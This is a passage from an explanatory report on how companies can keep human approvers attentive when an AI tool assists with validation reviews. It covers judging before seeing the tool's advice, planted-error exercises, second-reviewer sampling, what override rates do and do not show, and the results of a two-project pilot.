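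For the 400 tests, the company can count the AI tool's comments by function, script author and model version. If the tool comments on one in ten tests that use the screen and on none of the 45 that use the programming interface, the interface may have no faults, or the tool may be unable to read the interface's logs. The company should analyse the approver's decisions in the same way, because draft Annex 22's requirement to monitor reviewers would be hard to meet by looking at one signature at a time.

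### Judging before seeing the advice

Hiding the AI tool's comments until the approver has recorded a first view is the most direct way to keep the approver looking beyond them. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order for code review. In the 20-error example, the approver would find 12 errors alone, including three that the tool misses. If the approver then accepted 14 of the tool's 15 flags, as before, the total would rise to 17, leaving three undetected. This is the best case, because an approver who knows the tool's comments are coming may put less effort into the first look.

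There is little direct evidence for having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers labelled material themselves and then saw an AI's suggestions. They changed about 16% of their labels and still disagreed with the AI on about 52%. People who commit to a view first evidently do not just adopt the AI's. But they can disagree with the AI and still be wrong, so these figures do not show that the order improved anyone's judgement.

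Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, turn the idea into a protocol with four stages. Applied to the first run of test 217, it would work like this:

1. Pritchard reads the log without the AI comment. She records a provisional decision, the evidence she used and her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The platform shows the AI tool's recommendation, with a link from each claim to its evidence and a list of what the tool did not know. Here the list might say that the tool had no information about which other systems read released measurements.
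3. Pritchard answers three questions. How far does she agree? What evidence did she use that the tool did not, or the reverse? Where does her reasoning differ?
4. She signs a conclusion, and the record keeps her first view beside it.

If a claim lacks support, the reviewer has to record whether they resolved the problem, accepted it for a stated reason or withheld a decision. Huang and colleagues also advise against showing the model's confidence as a percentage unless someone has tested what the percentage means. That would rule out "98% confident" beside the display-delay theory.

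The second stage may be the most valuable for validation, because an approver who saw such a gap stated plainly would know what to check.

Nobody has yet tested the protocol on accountants or anyone else. Huang and colleagues have built software that checks whether the steps happened in order and whether the record is complete, but it does not measure how good the judgement is. Every participant in their proposed trial would make an initial estimate, so the trial could not show whether that first stage helps. They also warn that a wrong first view can itself become an anchor, and that people may answer the questions as a ritual. Experiments with auditors have found both aversion to AI advice and overreliance on it, so extra questions could encourage some reviewers to reject good advice.

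The protocol is practical for the 60 individual reviews but not for the set of 340. Some results reach individual review only because the AI tool commented on them, and an approver who can see this already knows part of its advice. The platform can avoid this by mixing these results with those from tests that were always going to be reviewed individually.

### Written reasons

Trying to make approvers think by asking them for a reason can backfire if only one of the two answers requires extra work. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than those who only had to click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. For most validation results this is a bad trade-off, because accepting a fault usually does more harm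 than investigating a good result.

A platform that lets the approver accept with one click but requires a paragraph for a rejection has the same design. The company should ask for equal effort either way. It can also ask for a fact that the approver can get only from the evidence, such as "What statuses did the measurement pass through, and for how long?" A reason like "reviewed and found acceptable" is useless because it fits every record, and a reason that the AI tool drafted is useless too. None of these experiments tested such factual questions, so the case for asking them rests on common sense.

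An AI tool's recommendations are quicker to check when each one links to the exact passage in the file, as the assistant's did in the debt cases. Explanations that only sound convincing may just make people more likely to accept the recommendations, as Bansal and colleagues found. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of AI agents found errors faster with a redesigned interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully.

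### Planted errors and caseload limits

A company cannot use live records alone to calculate what share of errors its approvers catch, because it does not know how many errors there were. Planted errors solve this problem, which is why nearly all the experiments above use them. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), offers the option of "mystery shopping", a version in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

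The company should plant some errors that the AI tool flags and some that it misses, and report the two catch rates separately. In the 20-error example, the combined rate rises from 60% to 75%, which would hide the fall from 60% to 20% among unflagged errors. The exercise should also include results without errors, because otherwise an approver could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

With only a few planted errors, the exercise gives a rough estimate of an approver's catch rate. An approver who catches one of five could have a true catch rate from about 1% to 72%, at 95% confidence. Catching four of 20 narrows the range to between 6% and 44%. A company will usually have to combine results from several approvers or several rounds, which also makes the exercise less of a test of any one person.

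The errors should go into copies of old files on a test system. Planting a false result in a live validation record would create unreliable data, which the rules forbid, and someone might forget to remove it. However, approvers may recognise an exercise and try harder. The experiments show that planted errors measure attention, but not that a programme of planted errors improves it.

The ICO also expects companies to give reviewers a manageable caseload, but it doesn't set a number. No experiment covered here directly compares different caseloads. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, workers who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. A limit is still worthwhile because a proper check is impossible in 18 seconds, though more time doesn't guarantee one. At five minutes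 each, a limit of 30 individual reviews a day comes to two and a half hours of work, and the 60 results would take two days. The company has to include those days in the upgrade plan, or reviewers will exceed the limit to meet the deadline.

### A second look at a sample

A second reviewer can recheck a sample of the results that the approver accepted. The sample must include results on which the AI tool made no comment, because most of the escaped errors are there. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports this with a simulation of food benefit payment checks in US states and territories. When the AI detects 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate by reviewing only the cases it flags, and 25 reach it by adding ordinary review of unflagged cases.

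The simulation also shows that if the second reviewer samples only unflagged cases, an error survives when the first reviewer mishandles its flag. In the 20-error example, the one flagged error that the approver dismissed would survive the same way. The second reviewer should therefore see some flagged cases as well as unflagged ones.

A small sample can miss a problem. In the example, the approver accepts 385 results, five of which are wrong. A random sample of 40 has about a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, and a sample of 100 has about a 78% chance. Both figures assume that the second reviewer recognises every error they see. A clean sample of 40 shows only that the error rate is probably below about 7%. For the riskiest tests, such as those of the release control, the company should re-examine every result and use random sampling for the rest.

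The second reviewer should not know what the approver or the AI tool concluded. Lijo applies this rule to audits of AI-assisted work. A reviewer who has already seen two favourable opinions may agree with them instead of judging the work independently, which is also the reason for hiding the advice from the approver.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The ICO expects companies to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. The log is useful, but you can't tell much about a reviewer from the override rate alone. In the 20-error example, three very different approvers would have nearly the same rate.

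| Approver | Disagreements with the AI tool | Override rate | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| The approver in the example | 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Catches every error | 5 | 1.25% | 0 |

A low override rate may mean that the tool is good, that the approver is not checking its output, or both. In Bhandari's case, the quality team presumably overrode few ratings at the packaging site, since each one looked reasonable. A high rate is easier to notice but also needs interpreting, because it can come from a poor tool or from a reviewer who distrusts AI.

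Amin's governance rules for the validation pilot withdraw a model for retraining if reviewers override it more than 20% of the time for two consecutive cycles, or if its accuracy falls by more than 10%. These are sensible triggers for catching a failing model, but they would never detect an inattentive reviewer, whose override rate approaches zero. The company also needs a lower limit on the override rate, and falling below it should trigger a round of planted errors or a larger second sample. If the approver then catches the unflagged errors, the low rate reflects a good tool. The logged reasons for overrides also help, because ten overrides that correct the tool's wording are much weaker evidence of attention than one that finds a missing test.

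### What the two-project pilot measured

Of the published evidence, Amin's pilot comes closest to AI-assisted validation under human approval, and it combined several of these remedies. Reviewers had to comment on each decision, and quality staff independently reviewed outputs that were high-risk or had confidence below 0.8. Amin compared 12 validation cycles that used the AI module with 12 that did not.

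| Measure | Result with AI and human review |
|---|---|
| Average cycle time | 32% shorter (95% confidence interval 25% to 38%) |
| Packages needing rework | About 38% fewer |
| Agreement on deviation ratings (kappa) | Rose from 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Accuracy against quality staff's consensus | Rose from 82% to 90% of 120 records |
| High-impact rating errors | 24% fewer |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. A rise in kappa is a good sign, but Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can exaggerate quality when everyone has seen the same AI suggestion. Three reviewers who all accept a wrong "minor" rating agree perfectly. The accuracy figure is better evidence because it uses an outside standard, though that standard was itself a consensus and the gain is about ten records.

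Amin also switched off parts of the system one at a time. Without human review, rework rose by about nine percentage points and kappa fell to 0.74, which suggests that the reviewers were contributing something. When Amin hid the cards explaining the AI's reasoning, reviewers' acceptance rate for its suggestions fell by 11 points. When Amin hid the confidence ranges, the rate at which they overrode the AI rose by 7 points. Amin takes this as evidence that the explanations build confidence and help reviewers calibrate their decisions. It could equally mean that the explanations made reviewers more deferential, as in Bansal and colleagues' research. Amin doesn't report whether the additional acceptances were correct, so readers can't tell which interpretation is right.

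Because the pilot ran in a sandbox, no reviewer faced a go-live deadline or had to answer for a real release. The pilot also did not count the errors that both the AI and the reviewers missed, which matters more to the approver of 400 tests. A company repeating the pilot could measure this at little cost by planting 20 errors that the tool is known to miss and recording how many the reviewers catch with and without the tool's advice.
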